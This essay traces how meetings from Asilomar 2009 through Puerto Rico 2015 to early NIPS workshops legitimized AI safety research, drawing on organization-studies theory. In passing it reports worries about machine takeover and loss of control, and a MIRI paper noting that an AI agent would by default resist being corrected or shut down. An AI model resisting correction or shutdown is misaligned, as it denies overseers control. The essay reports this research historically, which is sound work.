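# How conferences and summits legitimized AI safety as a research field

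## What is a field-configuring event, and how can one make a field legitimate?

AI safety is research and policy work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems, although the people who do it disagree about what it includes. Around 2009 a group of leading AI researchers met to consider the long-term dangers of AI and mostly set them aside. By 2023 governments were holding summits on the subject and founding institutes to study it. There were workshops, conference tracks and open letters in the years between, but it is unclear how much of the change they caused.

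A field-configuring event is a temporary gathering that shapes how a profession, technology or research field develops. The concept is central to the theory of such gatherings in organization studies, the branch of social science that studies how firms, professions and other organized groups behave. The standard account is *Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms* (Lampel and Meyer, 2008), the introduction to a journal issue whose cases range from the Booker Prize to the Olympic Games.

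### Fields and the events that shape them

In this literature, a field is wider than an academic discipline. Hoffman (2017) describes its members as sharing a system of meanings and dealing with one another more often, and with more at stake, than with outsiders. The field of heart surgery, for example, includes surgeons, device makers, regulators, insurers and journal editors.

According to Lampel and Meyer, fields begin as loose collections of people and organizations that meet occasionally. They start to meet more often, form rivalries and collaborations, and eventually interact enough for the field to develop durable structures. Around the same time, they begin to recognize that they belong to a field. They invest effort and money in it in the hope of later returns, and this investment raises the field's standing.

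Earlier theorists had explained that growth mostly through slow, continuous processes. Lampel and Meyer argued that short, local occasions can also turn a field in a new direction, and they gave six characteristics by which to recognize one:

1. The event brings people from different professions, organizations and places to a single location.
2. It is short, normally somewhere between a few hours and a few days.
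3. It leaves unstructured time for people to talk face to face.
4. It includes ceremony and theatre, such as prizes or staged demonstrations.
5. Participants exchange information and try to make sense of their situation together.
6. It produces contacts and reputation that people can use elsewhere and for other purposes.

Most academic conferences pass this test, but an open letter does not because people can sign it without meeting in person. Any influence it has must therefore come about in a different or more direct way.

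Events differ considerably in their authority to settle matters for their field, which Lampel and Meyer call their field mandate. The mandate is strong where key actors grant the event formal authority over some matter, or where the event has a near-monopoly on recognition. Lampel and Meyer's examples are the annual meetings of the American Bar Association and the DARPA Grand Challenge, the US government contest for self-driving vehicles. An event with a weak mandate is mainly a place where people talk, negotiate and start projects. Any influence that follows comes from overlapping circles of participants, not from the gathering as a body.

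A strong-mandate event tends to leave historians a dated decision, whereas the effects of a weak-mandate event are spread across collaborations and careers, where they are easy to miss and easy to exaggerate. A workshop on an unfashionable research topic will nearly always have a weak mandate.

Events also do different things as a field ages. According to Lampel and Meyer, events in an emerging field mostly set standards, define practices, establish a vocabulary and position the field relative to its neighbours. They cite a study of the first nanotechnology investment conference, which traced how a scientific technology became a recognized commercial sector. Events in a mature field mostly reproduce it. Participants refine beliefs they already hold, guard the field's boundaries and hold ceremonies that honour its dominant norms, so even a large conference may change very little.

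### Three kinds of legitimacy

Legitimacy is the general perception that an activity is proper and worth doing, by the standards of those who judge it. This perception may not match the activity's actual value. In *Managing Legitimacy*, Suchman (1995) drew on the literature to distinguish three forms of legitimacy, based on the grounds for the judgement.

A young computer scientist is deciding whether to spend two years on a topic that her colleagues doubt. Pragmatic legitimacy depends on the audience's self-interest, so she asks whether good conferences would accept the papers, whether a hiring committee would count them, and whether anyone would fund the work. Moral legitimacy depends on whether people approve of the activity as right. She asks whether the topic is a responsible use of her training or a way of frightening the public about nothing. Cognitive legitimacy depends on whether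 people can understand the activity and, in the strongest case, take it for granted. In *Moral multiplexity*, Reinecke and Bommel tie it to the assumptions people use to place a thing in a category they already know. She asks whether she can explain the topic over lunch without it sounding like science fiction, and whether a reviewer could tell a good result from a bad one. Her office neighbour, who works in the established field of image recognition, never faces these questions.

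A field can have one of the three kinds of legitimacy without the others. A rich donor can quickly make a topic pragmatically attractive while most of the profession still thinks it silly, and people can agree that a danger deserves study without seeing how anyone would study it.

*Field-Configuring Events as Temporary Sites for Institutional Change in Sport*, by Read, Skinner and colleagues, uses a distinction from the organization scholars Haack and Sieweke between two kinds of judgement. A first-order judgement is what someone privately thinks of an activity. A second-order judgement is that person's estimate of which opinion prevails among colleagues or in the field, and it predicts behaviour better. A profession may therefore contain many people who privately consider a topic worthwhile but keep quiet because each expects to lose reputation by speaking. This matters for events because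 these people need to find out about one another rather than be persuaded.

### How a gathering could confer legitimacy

The process starts with who attends. An outsider learns nothing about the wider profession's views when only believers attend, but if respected people with no stake in the topic also come, everyone present can observe how they react, and so can anyone who later reads the list of participants. Read and colleagues point out that people at an event pick up cues about the dominant judgement and may conclude that a deviant opinion has become safe to express. Conversations in corridors and at dinners probably matter as much as lectures, since senior figures will say things over a meal that they would not put in a paper.

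People of different backgrounds who talk to each other then have to agree on words. Breaking a worry about the future into named problems, with some idea of what would count as progress, makes it look like a research topic and gives researchers something to work on. Two survey experiments with 1,866 participants in total support the importance of this step. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler, 2026) varied the information participants had about an organization, including signs of authorization and endorsement. The strongest and most consistent predictor of whether they thought the organization proper was how well it seemed to fit a known category. Participants judged organizations, not research topics, so the result carries over only by analogy. If it does carry over, a description that makes a strange idea resemble ordinary science will help it more than famous supporters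 will.

Endorsement still matters, and an event makes it visible. A keynote speech, a joint statement or a group photograph shows absent colleagues that certain people were willing to appear in public with the topic. Read and colleagues list four strategies for influencing judgements of legitimacy: argument, building up one's own credibility, staging a consensus, and inducement or coercion. Conferences are especially well suited to staging a consensus. This strategy acts on second-order judgements, or people's beliefs about what others think, so it can succeed even if no participant has privately changed their mind. That is a reason for caution about declarations that everybody signs.

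Participants can keep using the reputation and money they gain at an event after it ends. Lampel and Meyer illustrate this with early bicycle races, which judged machines only on speed but gave winning inventors a reputation they could use outside racing. Similarly, a researcher goes home with a co-author, an invitation or a funder's contact details, and a funder goes home with a list of eminent names to show its board. This standing then leads to jobs and grants, so the young computer scientist's pragmatic questions begin to have better answers.

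The organizers of a field-configuring event do not control who benefits from it. In the late 1990s Rob Stuart, a fellow at the Rockefeller Family Fund, held a series of planning meetings to turn a loose movement of technology advisers to American charities into an organized field. The meetings culminated in a three-day conference at Kykuit, New York, where he meant to launch a national strategy. The field gained recognition, but the foundation officers who attended withdrew their support from Stuart and gave it to NPower, a rival backed by Microsoft.

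### The cochlear-implant conferences

Raghu Garud's study of the cochlear implant, which Lampel and Meyer published in the same issue, follows one dispute through three meetings. A cochlear implant gives deaf people some hearing by electrically stimulating the auditory nerve. In the 1980s, developers disagreed about whether its basic design should use one electrode or several. Each side had its own product to defend, so they used the conferences to compete commercially as well as to exchange results.

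Garud did his fieldwork at conferences. The two camps argued bitterly at the 1985 meeting of the American Academy of Otolaryngology, the ear, nose and throat specialists' association, and again in 1987 before a different profession, at the meeting of the American Speech Language and Hearing Association. The US National Institutes of Health then hosted a third conference to set a standard, and that conference settled the dispute. It was officially a "consensus" conference, a word that Lampel and Meyer call euphemistic. Implants with several electrodes later became the standard design.

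Unlike the other two, the third conference had a mandate to set standards. Drawing on earlier work by Garud and Michael Rappa, Lampel and Meyer explain that agencies such as the National Institutes of Health issue general guidelines, which each company interprets to suit its own technology. A standard-setting conference brings the rival interpretations together under the agency's authority and can make one of them the accepted interpretation. The two professional meetings had drawn the audience and aired the arguments but had no comparable power to settle the dispute.

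It is harder to say how much the conference contributed to the result. If the device with several electrodes worked better, surgeons and patients would presumably have found this out eventually without it. The conference may have brought the decision forward and made it public, which matters a great deal to competing companies but explains less about why the technology took the form it did. The same difficulty arises with AI safety, where the technology was changing while people met to discuss it.

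### When conferences change the rules

In *Discourse, Field-Configuring Events, and Change in Organizations and Institutional Fields*, Hardy and Maguire (2010) studied the United Nations conference that led to the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants. The convention established global regulations for several dangerous chemicals, with an exception for the insecticide DDT. They argue that the conference created several separate settings for discussion, and that the texts participants wrote, circulated and read in them made room for new narratives about the chemicals. These narratives then changed the field and its organizations through three mechanisms, which they call domination, interpretation and translation. The organization scholar Elke Schüßler quotes their description of international conferences as "catalysts of change". The metaphor is apt and also modest, because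 it implies that conferences speed up change whose ingredients are already present.

Two properties of an event help explain why only some gatherings have such effects. Temporal boundedness is how strongly people feel that the event is a fixed deadline for settling something. Interactional openness is how much the event lets people who do not normally meet talk to and influence one another.

The International Olympic Committee called the 1999 Lausanne conference on doping in sport after police arrests at the 1998 Tour de France exposed widespread doping in cycling. The committee intended to propose an anti-doping agency of its own. About 580 people attended for two and a half days, with a definite proposal to accept or reject. Governments that had been fighting doping separately met there and found that they agreed. They vetoed the committee's plan and made the committee give up some control,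 which opened the way to the World Anti-Doping Agency.

Read and colleagues, who studied 624 newspaper articles and archival documents, attribute the outcome partly to this visible agreement and partly to timing. Two months earlier, news had broken that Olympic officials took bribes over the choice of Salt Lake City for the 2002 Winter Games, so the host's own legitimacy was already in doubt. Such an outside shock can lead people to voice judgements they had been suppressing. A sudden advance in AI could have the same effect, and a meeting held soon afterwards might then be credited with changes that the advance largely caused.

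### Objections to the theory

Researchers have tended to study events that had a visible effect. Read and colleagues say they chose Lausanne because it had led to significant disruption. In *Field-configuring events*, Schüßler, Grabher and Müller-Seitz (2015) observe that the literature has favoured events with strong mandates, such as the Olympics and the Grammy awards, and single events or series in single fields. They add that management scholars have looked mainly for novelty, despite growing evidence that a series of events can just keep a field going, as *On melting summits* (2014) found of the UN climate conferences. Cases chosen because they succeeded cannot show how often conferences succeed, since many meetings with the same mixture of people and the same speeches may have had no effect and never been written up.

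Part of the problem is the definition. If a field-configuring event must by definition shape its field, then the claim that such events shape fields is true by definition and tells us nothing about real events. The six characteristics avoid this problem because an observer can check all of them during the event, before knowing its effects. Lampel and Meyer say that events often fail to achieve what their organizers intended. If applied consistently, the criteria would therefore identify failures as well as successes, and we would learn the most from comparing the two.

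The direction of causation is a more serious problem. Lampel and Meyer describe events as both products and drivers of their fields. A growing field generates conferences, and the conferences help it grow further. Schüßler's work with Leonhard Dobusch on the German music industry shows how strongly a field can shape its events. They counted 27 events at which people discussed copyright. Only 3 took place in 1997, against 20 in 2009, and most of the newly founded ones leaned towards reform or radical change. File-sharing, beginning with Napster, upended the business in those years. Schüßler therefore treats changes in the set of events as a reflection of changes in the field. Frequent AI safety meetings could likewise be the result of interest that came from somewhere else.

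Critics also say that the concept is too loose to explain much, a complaint that Schüßler and colleagues report as common. *Institutional work at field-configuring events* (Burke and Knight, 2011) calls research in the area "often highly descriptive". Listing the functions that a conference can serve does not show that a particular conference served them. Most of the cases also come from commerce. *Wissenschaftliche Events als konstitutive Merkmale neuer Felder von Wissenschaft* (2020), a German-language study of nanoscience, notes that organization scholars had applied the idea to festivals and trade fairs in economic sectors, but that the role of scientific meetings in forming nanoscience had received hardly any attention.

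None of the cases above concerns AI. Applying the theory to AI safety therefore extends it, and the fit has to be shown for each event.

### Four traces of legitimacy

Nobody can observe legitimacy directly, so a claim that a meeting conferred it needs indirect evidence. Funding, publication venues, lasting institutions, and the stated views of people who had been sceptical are reasonably easy to find and date. These are evidence of the field's standing. Showing whether researchers changed their priorities or companies changed their conduct requires separate evidence.

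Money means grants and budgets for work under the field's name, especially from new funders. It is the clearest sign of pragmatic legitimacy, but it can mislead because the donor who funds the research has sometimes also funded the conference. In that case, the donor may have been committed to the field before the event.

A publication venue is a workshop, conference track or journal section that accepts papers on the topic. When the organizers of a mainstream conference create one, they treat the topic as a recognizable kind of research, which is close to what cognitive legitimacy means. The number of papers can overstate how much new research a venue prompts, since researchers may relabel work they were doing anyway.

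Lasting institutions are bodies with staff and a budget that outlive the meeting where they were announced. Their survival is stronger evidence of a field's legitimacy than the announcement was. However, they may not keep their original purpose, and a change of name or remit can matter as much as a closure.

The views of former sceptics are the closest measure of legitimacy. Praise from people who always supported the topic is weak evidence, even if it grows warmer after a successful conference. A critic who later calls the subject respectable and explains why provides stronger evidence. If the critic cites a discussion at a particular meeting, that supports the theory that conferences helped legitimize the field. Citing the performance of a new AI system supports the main rival explanation, that progress in AI did so. Many former critics will give no reason, and some will have changed only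 their judgment of what is safe to say, not their opinion of the field.

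## Why did a 2009 meeting set the worry aside and a 2015 meeting take it up?

In February 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers discussed whether machines might improve themselves until nobody could control them, and suggested telling the public that this was unlikely. In January 2015 a larger group took up the same question in Puerto Rico. Its members called for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and 37 teams had grants by July. Several people attended both meetings, which makes the two unusually easy to compare. But AI had changed considerably in the six years between them, so it is hard to know how much credit the second meeting deserves.

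### Two earlier attempts

In June 1972, ten men met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. All but one came from AI research or the computer industry. Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, organized the conference with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs their discussions from archival papers. The participants feared that people would lose control of systems they could not understand, that tyrants would use computers to watch and coerce their subjects, and that countries would compete ruthlessly over the technology. In a questionnaire, Michie also asked them whether there was a significant risk of an eventual machine "take-over".

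John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, nevertheless said it was "too early to speculate". The group signed a statement that recommended no action and said the technology needed more time to develop. Powell considers this excuse disingenuous and attributes it partly to faith that AI would help solve its own problems and partly to money. The mathematician James Lighthill was then completing a review that would turn British funding away from Michie's kind of research. As the conference approached, Michie's agenda expanded from threats alone to include benefits. He tried to arrange a second conference for 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find the funding and participants. The subject had no pragmatic legitimacy, since researchers who depended on grants had little to gain from discussing the dangers of their own work.

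The Singularity Summits later brought the subject plenty of attention. The Singularity Institute, a small Californian non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started these public conferences in 2006 to discuss AI that would surpass human intelligence. They attracted futurists, technology investors and journalists, but did little for the institute's academic standing. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, first met the institute's supporters in 2007. He recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that many different people thought its views "wacky" and "silly". No impressive experts had endorsed them, so he assumed that experts had strong objections they weren't bothering to state.

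### The 2009 panel

The 2009 panel included prominent AI experts. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft convened it in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Tom Mitchell, who wrote a well-known machine learning textbook, and Sebastian Thrun, whose self-driving car won the DARPA Grand Challenge in 2005. After several months of discussion by email and phone, 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

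The chairs of the 2009 meeting chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to consider the dangers of recombinant DNA. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) limits the comparison. The biologists had only recently learned to modify genetic material, and a moratorium on the research was fresh in their minds, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought the urgency came from non-experts, at a time when there was a book and a forthcoming film on the theme that "the Singularity is near".

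One of the panel's three subgroups, on "pace, concerns, control", reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. Its members reported "overall skepticism" about this and about any large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to nearer problems. But they agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable. Some also wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion, distinguish its possible forms, and estimate how likely and how dangerous each was.

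The subgroup on shorter-term challenges recommended research on privacy, on passing control smoothly between people and machines, and on systems that can explain their reasoning and their uncertainty. Its members also imagined malicious software that would study its victims for a long time and then act in secret. They knew of no such attack, but wanted defensive research to begin before one occurred. The subgroup on ethical and legal issues discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious mistake, and how people would respond to machines that only appeared to care about them.

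Much of this would count as AI safety research today. The panel's members endorsed a good part of the work but rejected the fear that might have made it urgent, because they thought the outcome improbable. AI was advancing slowly then, and that kind of judgement can change when progress speeds up. The panel also described the fear as the concern of novelists and futurists, so a researcher who took it seriously risked being seen as one.

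Newspaper coverage did not convey the panel's reassurance. The *New York Times* reported on the panel in July 2009 under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and four others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute held its inaugural conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Conn (2015), in *2015: An Amazing Year in Review*, put the attendance at about 80. The participants included university researchers, economists, lawyers, and staff from Google and its AI company DeepMind. Others came from the small organizations that already worked on the risks of AI, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed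 at Oxford.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organizers admitted no media and applied Chatham House rules, promising not to share anyone's talk or statements without permission. When Karnofsky began meeting people who worked in machine learning in 2013, he got the sense that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of appearing unserious. Privacy probably mattered a good deal because it let researchers find out what others thought with much less risk of appearing unserious.

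Those invited to the 2015 meeting could also see that established figures in AI were organizing it. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel, sat on the scientific organizing committee. So did the three founders of DeepMind, the president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had supported MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, helped pay for the event.

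The programme opened with law, economics and the question of when human-level AI might arrive. The session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, did not begin until four o'clock on the Sunday. By then the participants had spent most of two days on subjects that nobody found embarrassing, with more than two hours after lunch on both days for "free play" and discussion groups on the beach. The 2009 panel had treated the intelligence explosion as a popular anxiety, but the 2015 programme included it among other topics, such as liability for self-driving cars. If Thaler is right that people most readily accept what fits a category they know, the order of the programme may have helped the idea gain acceptance.

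Conn wrote that essentially everyone had signed an open letter by the end of the 2015 meeting. The letter called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, summed up as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Few AI researchers could object to that, and the letter eventually collected more than 8,000 signatures.

A longer document set out the research that the signatories were supporting. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, drafted it with input from the participants. They divided the short-term computer science into four problems:

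- **Verification** is proving that a system has the formal properties its designers want.
- **Validity** is ensuring that a system with those properties does not behave badly anyway. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible, which can succeed by repeatedly dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again.
- **Security** is preventing people from deliberately manipulating the system.
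- **Control** is keeping meaningful human authority over a system after it starts to operate.

For the long term, they argued that people could support some research on the dangers of human-level AI without expecting it soon. A homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire, and similarly a non-negligible chance of very powerful AI would justify a modest investment. Someone who had shared the scepticism of 2009 could accept this argument without revising their view of what was likely.

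Russell and colleagues presented their agenda as a natural continuation of the 2009 panel. The 2015 version quotes both the panel's statement of "overall skepticism" and its call for more research, in a passage that GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reproduces. The agenda thus used a report intended partly to calm the public as support for studying the danger.

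At the end of the conference, Musk announced a $10 million gift for a grants programme that the Future of Life Institute would run. Nearly 300 teams applied, asking for about $100 million, and on 1 July the institute announced awards totalling $7 million to 37 of them. Some planned to teach AI systems what people want by having them observe human behaviour. Others proposed to study human control of weapons or the economic effects of AI. The recipients included Manuela Veloso and Thomas Dietterich, who had both sat on the 2009 panel.

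### How the conference affected one funder

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) later became a major funder of AI safety. It published its reasoning at several points, so outsiders can check roughly what it believed before and after the conference.

Karnofsky had written at length in 2012 about why he was sceptical of MIRI. In January 2014 he and his colleagues began a brief investigation of AI risk and asked several AI researchers for their views. By June he guessed that the field was neglecting a problem that action might help address, and he hoped to make it a priority if that proved correct. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out that summer. Instead it received a good deal of praise, Russell publicly agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. He later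 called this the "most dramatic update" in his thinking.

The investigators then learned of the Puerto Rico conference, paused their work and sent two people, Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy described the conference as "a major update". The open letter had made it fairly clear that many people with relevant expertise thought useful research could begin. The staff put AI risk in their second tier of priorities, below biosecurity and alongside geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. They were also unsure how much would be left to fund after Musk's gift.

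Karnofsky did not think the letter's signatories had endorsed Bostrom's arguments, because its wording was too broad. But he reasoned that if experts had been holding back a decisive objection, it should have come out when so many of them spent three days discussing the subject, and his representatives had heard none. This changed his estimate of what other people believed, which Haack and Sieweke call a second-order judgement.

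The August 2015 report from GiveWell, where Open Philanthropy began, used the letter less convincingly. GiveWell's staff were uncertain whether the signatories had meant to support research on losing control of AI. They reasoned that the problem deserved to be taken more seriously if the signatories had meant to, and that otherwise the signatories had signed without paying attention, which was itself a reason for concern. Because GiveWell counted both possibilities in favour of its argument, we cannot learn much from it about what the signatories believed.

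The conference also gave Open Philanthropy something to fund. Its staff reviewed the applications to Musk's programme with help from Dario Amodei, then one of their technical advisers and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that there were more good proposals than money, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. They valued the grant partly because this was the field's first formal call for proposals, and they wanted academics to feel that applying had been worth their time. Their complaints were that there were fewer very strong proposals than the institute had led them to expect, that some strong ones from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

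In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. The sequence suggests that the conference sped up and firmed up a decision Open Philanthropy was already likely to make. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen's much later account of those early years, mentions how fast AI was progressing and how few philanthropists were involved, but not the conference.

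### The two meetings compared

The table compares the two meetings on Lampel and Meyer's six criteria for a field-configuring event, then on the four traces of legitimacy.

| | Asilomar, 2009 | Puerto Rico, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Varied professions and organizations | Partly: several universities and companies, but nearly all AI researchers | Yes: also economists, lawyers, philosophers and investors |
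| Short duration | Two days, after months of correspondence | Friday evening to Monday lunch |
| Unstructured time | Probably: the chairs wanted a place for reflection | More than two hours on each full day |
| Ceremony and theatre | A site with historic associations | A banquet, Musk's talk and the announcement of his gift |
| Shared sense-making | Yes | Yes |
| Contacts and reputation for use elsewhere | A report that others could cite | Signatures, a research agenda and access to donors |
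| Money | None attached | $7 million awarded within six months |
| Publication venues | None directly | None directly, though the organizers promoted the topic at AI conferences |
| Lasting institutions | Indirectly, a study at Stanford | A policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge |
| Former sceptics | The panel was sceptical | At least seven of its members signed the letter |

The two meetings look much alike on the six criteria. Both were short, private enough for reflection and full of eminent people, so their format cannot explain the different results. They differed most clearly in who attended. The 2009 panel consisted almost entirely of AI researchers, and its subgroup on ethics and law recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars because they were absent. At the 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, AI researchers met people who had spent years working on the risks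 of AI and others who could fund research, so interactional openness was much higher.

The four traces favour Puerto Rico, but less than the table may suggest. The 2009 AAAI panel did have a lasting result, though it took five years. In 2014 Horvitz started its successor, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford, whose founding questions included whether people might lose control of AI systems. Bostrom was to direct the policy centre that Musk's money helped to start, and his Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. As for venues, AAAI hosted a workshop on AI and ethics later in January 2015, far too soon for the Puerto Rico conference to have caused it.

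Members of the 2009 panel who signed the 2015 letter had not necessarily become less sceptical. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of participants' biographies, includes five of the panel's members: Margaret Boden, Dietterich, Mitchell, David Parkes and Selman. All five signed the letter, as did Horvitz and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. The 2009 report described the mood of the group, so any of the seven may have been less sceptical than the rest. They could also have signed without changing their minds, because the panel had recommended similar research. Etzioni evidently remained sceptical. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that he had called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex", and that many prominent researchers still thought Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction.

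### Was Puerto Rico the turning point?

The best-known description of the 2015 meeting as a turning point comes from Nate Soares of MIRI, in *An Astounding Year* (July 2015). He arrived expecting to answer objections to the idea that superintelligent machines could be dangerous, but found a quickly forming consensus that there were serious challenges ahead. He expected that some people would one day see the conference as the birthplace of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

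Soares was there, and his surprise is some evidence, since he had expected resistance. But he was also an interested party. MIRI had received $300,000 in grants from the new programme, Russell and Selman had just become its research advisers, and its summer fundraiser was due to open the next day. It therefore had a strong incentive to tell donors that opinion was shifting in its favour.

Selman gave a different explanation at the conference. In the slides of his talk, included in *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the 2009 panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside AI alarmist. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The first of several causes he listed was that machine perception was finally starting to work.

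His reasoning was technical. For decades researchers had built methods for planning, reasoning and making decisions on the assumption that something else would give the machine a description of its surroundings. Nothing could do this well, so the methods stayed largely in the laboratory. Even Thrun's prize-winning car had driven more or less "blind" in 2005. Once computers could recognize objects and speech, engineers could connect the older methods to the real world. Much of the improvement came from deep learning, which relied on ideas from the mid-1980s that had needed far more data and computing power. Many researchers had given up on it. After failing to predict such a large advance, they must have found it harder to feel comfortable about the next one.

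Selman is a better witness than Soares on this question. He co-chaired the 2009 panel and helped organize the 2015 conference, so he knew both groups and had no obvious reason to play down the conference. More importantly, he spoke while the conference was still in progress and described a change that had come about since 2009, so the conference can hardly have caused it.

The people who made the argument respectable had also taken it up before the conference. Russell had discussed how hard it is to give an AI system acceptable goals with GiveWell in February 2014, ten months earlier, and *Superintelligence* had appeared that summer. Horvitz's study at Stanford was under way. Musk had already spoken publicly about the dangers of AI, so his gift is weak evidence that the conference persuaded him, although Soares believed Musk gave it because he was impressed by how quickly researchers were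 taking up the problem.

Technical progress does not fully explain the change. Deep learning broke through in image recognition in 2012, but over the next two years Karnofsky still found machine learning researchers uninterested or afraid of looking foolish. They could see the progress, as could Etzioni and the other critics in the *New Yorker*, who concluded that robots could still barely open a door. Faster progress made the old reassurance harder to defend, but researchers still had to decide which problems to work on and find the money. In January 2015, Selman found no consensus about what to do. He thought the most promising course was to agree on safeguards that would keep AI systems within acceptable limits, which is roughly the approach the priorities document took.

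The 2009 panel was a well-organized meeting of the field's leaders, but it did not produce a research programme while AI was advancing slowly. There is no comparable case of the years after 2014 without a conference, so its effect can only be estimated roughly. AI researchers would probably have become more willing to discuss the danger anyway, but organized funding would probably have started later and perhaps gone to fewer academics.

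The change was limited even after the conference. Karnofsky wrote in May 2016 that AI and machine learning still gave researchers little incentive, "culturally and institutionally", to work on these risks. Musk had by then turned his attention to OpenAI, the AI company he had helped found. Young computer scientists could now find grants and cite famous supporters, but they could not yet assume that their departments would give them credit for the work.

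### The Asilomar principles of 2017

The Future of Life Institute held its next large AI conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, where Horvitz and Selman had held their meeting. This time the organizers wanted the participants to agree on principles. They condensed recommendations from existing reports on AI and society into a draft list and asked the participants to comment before they arrived. At the conference, small groups discussed and rewrote the principles, and then everyone voted. The organizers kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported.

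Five of the principles concern research, 13 concern ethics and values, and five concern the longer term. They include cooperation between AI developers to avoid cutting corners on safety, and strict controls on systems that can improve themselves. Another is that, without a consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The 2009 panel, which met at the same site eight years earlier, had been ready to reassure the public about such limits.

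Thousands of people signed the principles, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the deep learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, Stephen Hawking and Musk. The high threshold for agreement made the list credible as a statement of common ground, but it also favoured wording that committed nobody to much. A principle that most participants supported but a fifth opposed would have been left out, however important it was.

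The conference had no authority over the companies whose leaders attended, so it had little power to direct the field. In 2018 the California legislature passed a resolution supporting the principles, which gave them some official standing but imposed no duties on AI developers.

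## How did AI safety enter the machine learning conferences?

Musk's grants paid people to work on AI safety, but hiring committees could not judge the quality of the work by them. In machine learning, they rely largely on conference papers. Most sciences publish in journals and use conferences to discuss results, but machine learning researchers submit full papers to a few large annual conferences, where reviewers reject most of them. A student's job offers depend heavily on their record of acceptances. The main conferences are NeurIPS (abbreviated NIPS until 2018), ICML and ICLR, while AAAI and IJCAI cover AI more broadly. A doctoral student whose topic does not fit any of them can work for years without producing anything an employer would recognize.

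### What a place on the programme is worth

The easiest way to get a new topic onto a conference programme is through a workshop, a side meeting of about a day that volunteers propose and run. The organizers choose the papers themselves, so acceptance is easier and counts for less, but it still gives a student an audience and a reason to attend. Main-track papers compete with papers on every other topic, and their reviewers may have no interest in safety. Acceptance there brings researchers full credit but does little to set safety apart as a subject.

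When a conference creates a special track, it names the topic in its call for papers, finds reviewers who know the subject, and publishes the accepted papers in its proceedings. At a dedicated conference, the field's members set the standards. That gives them more freedom, but acceptance there helps a career only if people outside the field respect the conference.

The main track of a leading conference therefore has a strong field mandate, while a workshop has a weak one and gets some of its standing from its host conference.

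### The first sessions

The AAAI workshop took place in Austin, Texas, on 25 January 2015, three weeks after the Puerto Rico conference. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, organized it and edited the proceedings, *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics, Papers from the 2015 AAAI Workshop* (Walsh, 2015). One of the papers came from MIRI, which had released it in October 2014 and announced it in *New paper* (2014). The MIRI paper introduced the term "corrigible" for an AI system that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist.

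At the main AAAI conference that week, Stuart Russell spoke to about 500 people about the long-term future of AI. Conn also reports that the Future of Life Institute had a booth at ICML in July, where Richard Mallah talked to hundreds of researchers, and that two dinners near San Francisco brought the institute's grant recipients together with other researchers.

The first large session on AI safety at a machine learning conference was "Algorithms Among Us", a symposium at NIPS in December 2015. Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan organized it with help from the Future of Life Institute. Their announcement, in *NIPS 2015* by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), listed privacy, military robotics, employment and liability as the main concerns. They appealed to the profession's self-interest, urging machine learning researchers to join the public debate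 "so as not to become the victim of it", as had happened in genetic engineering.

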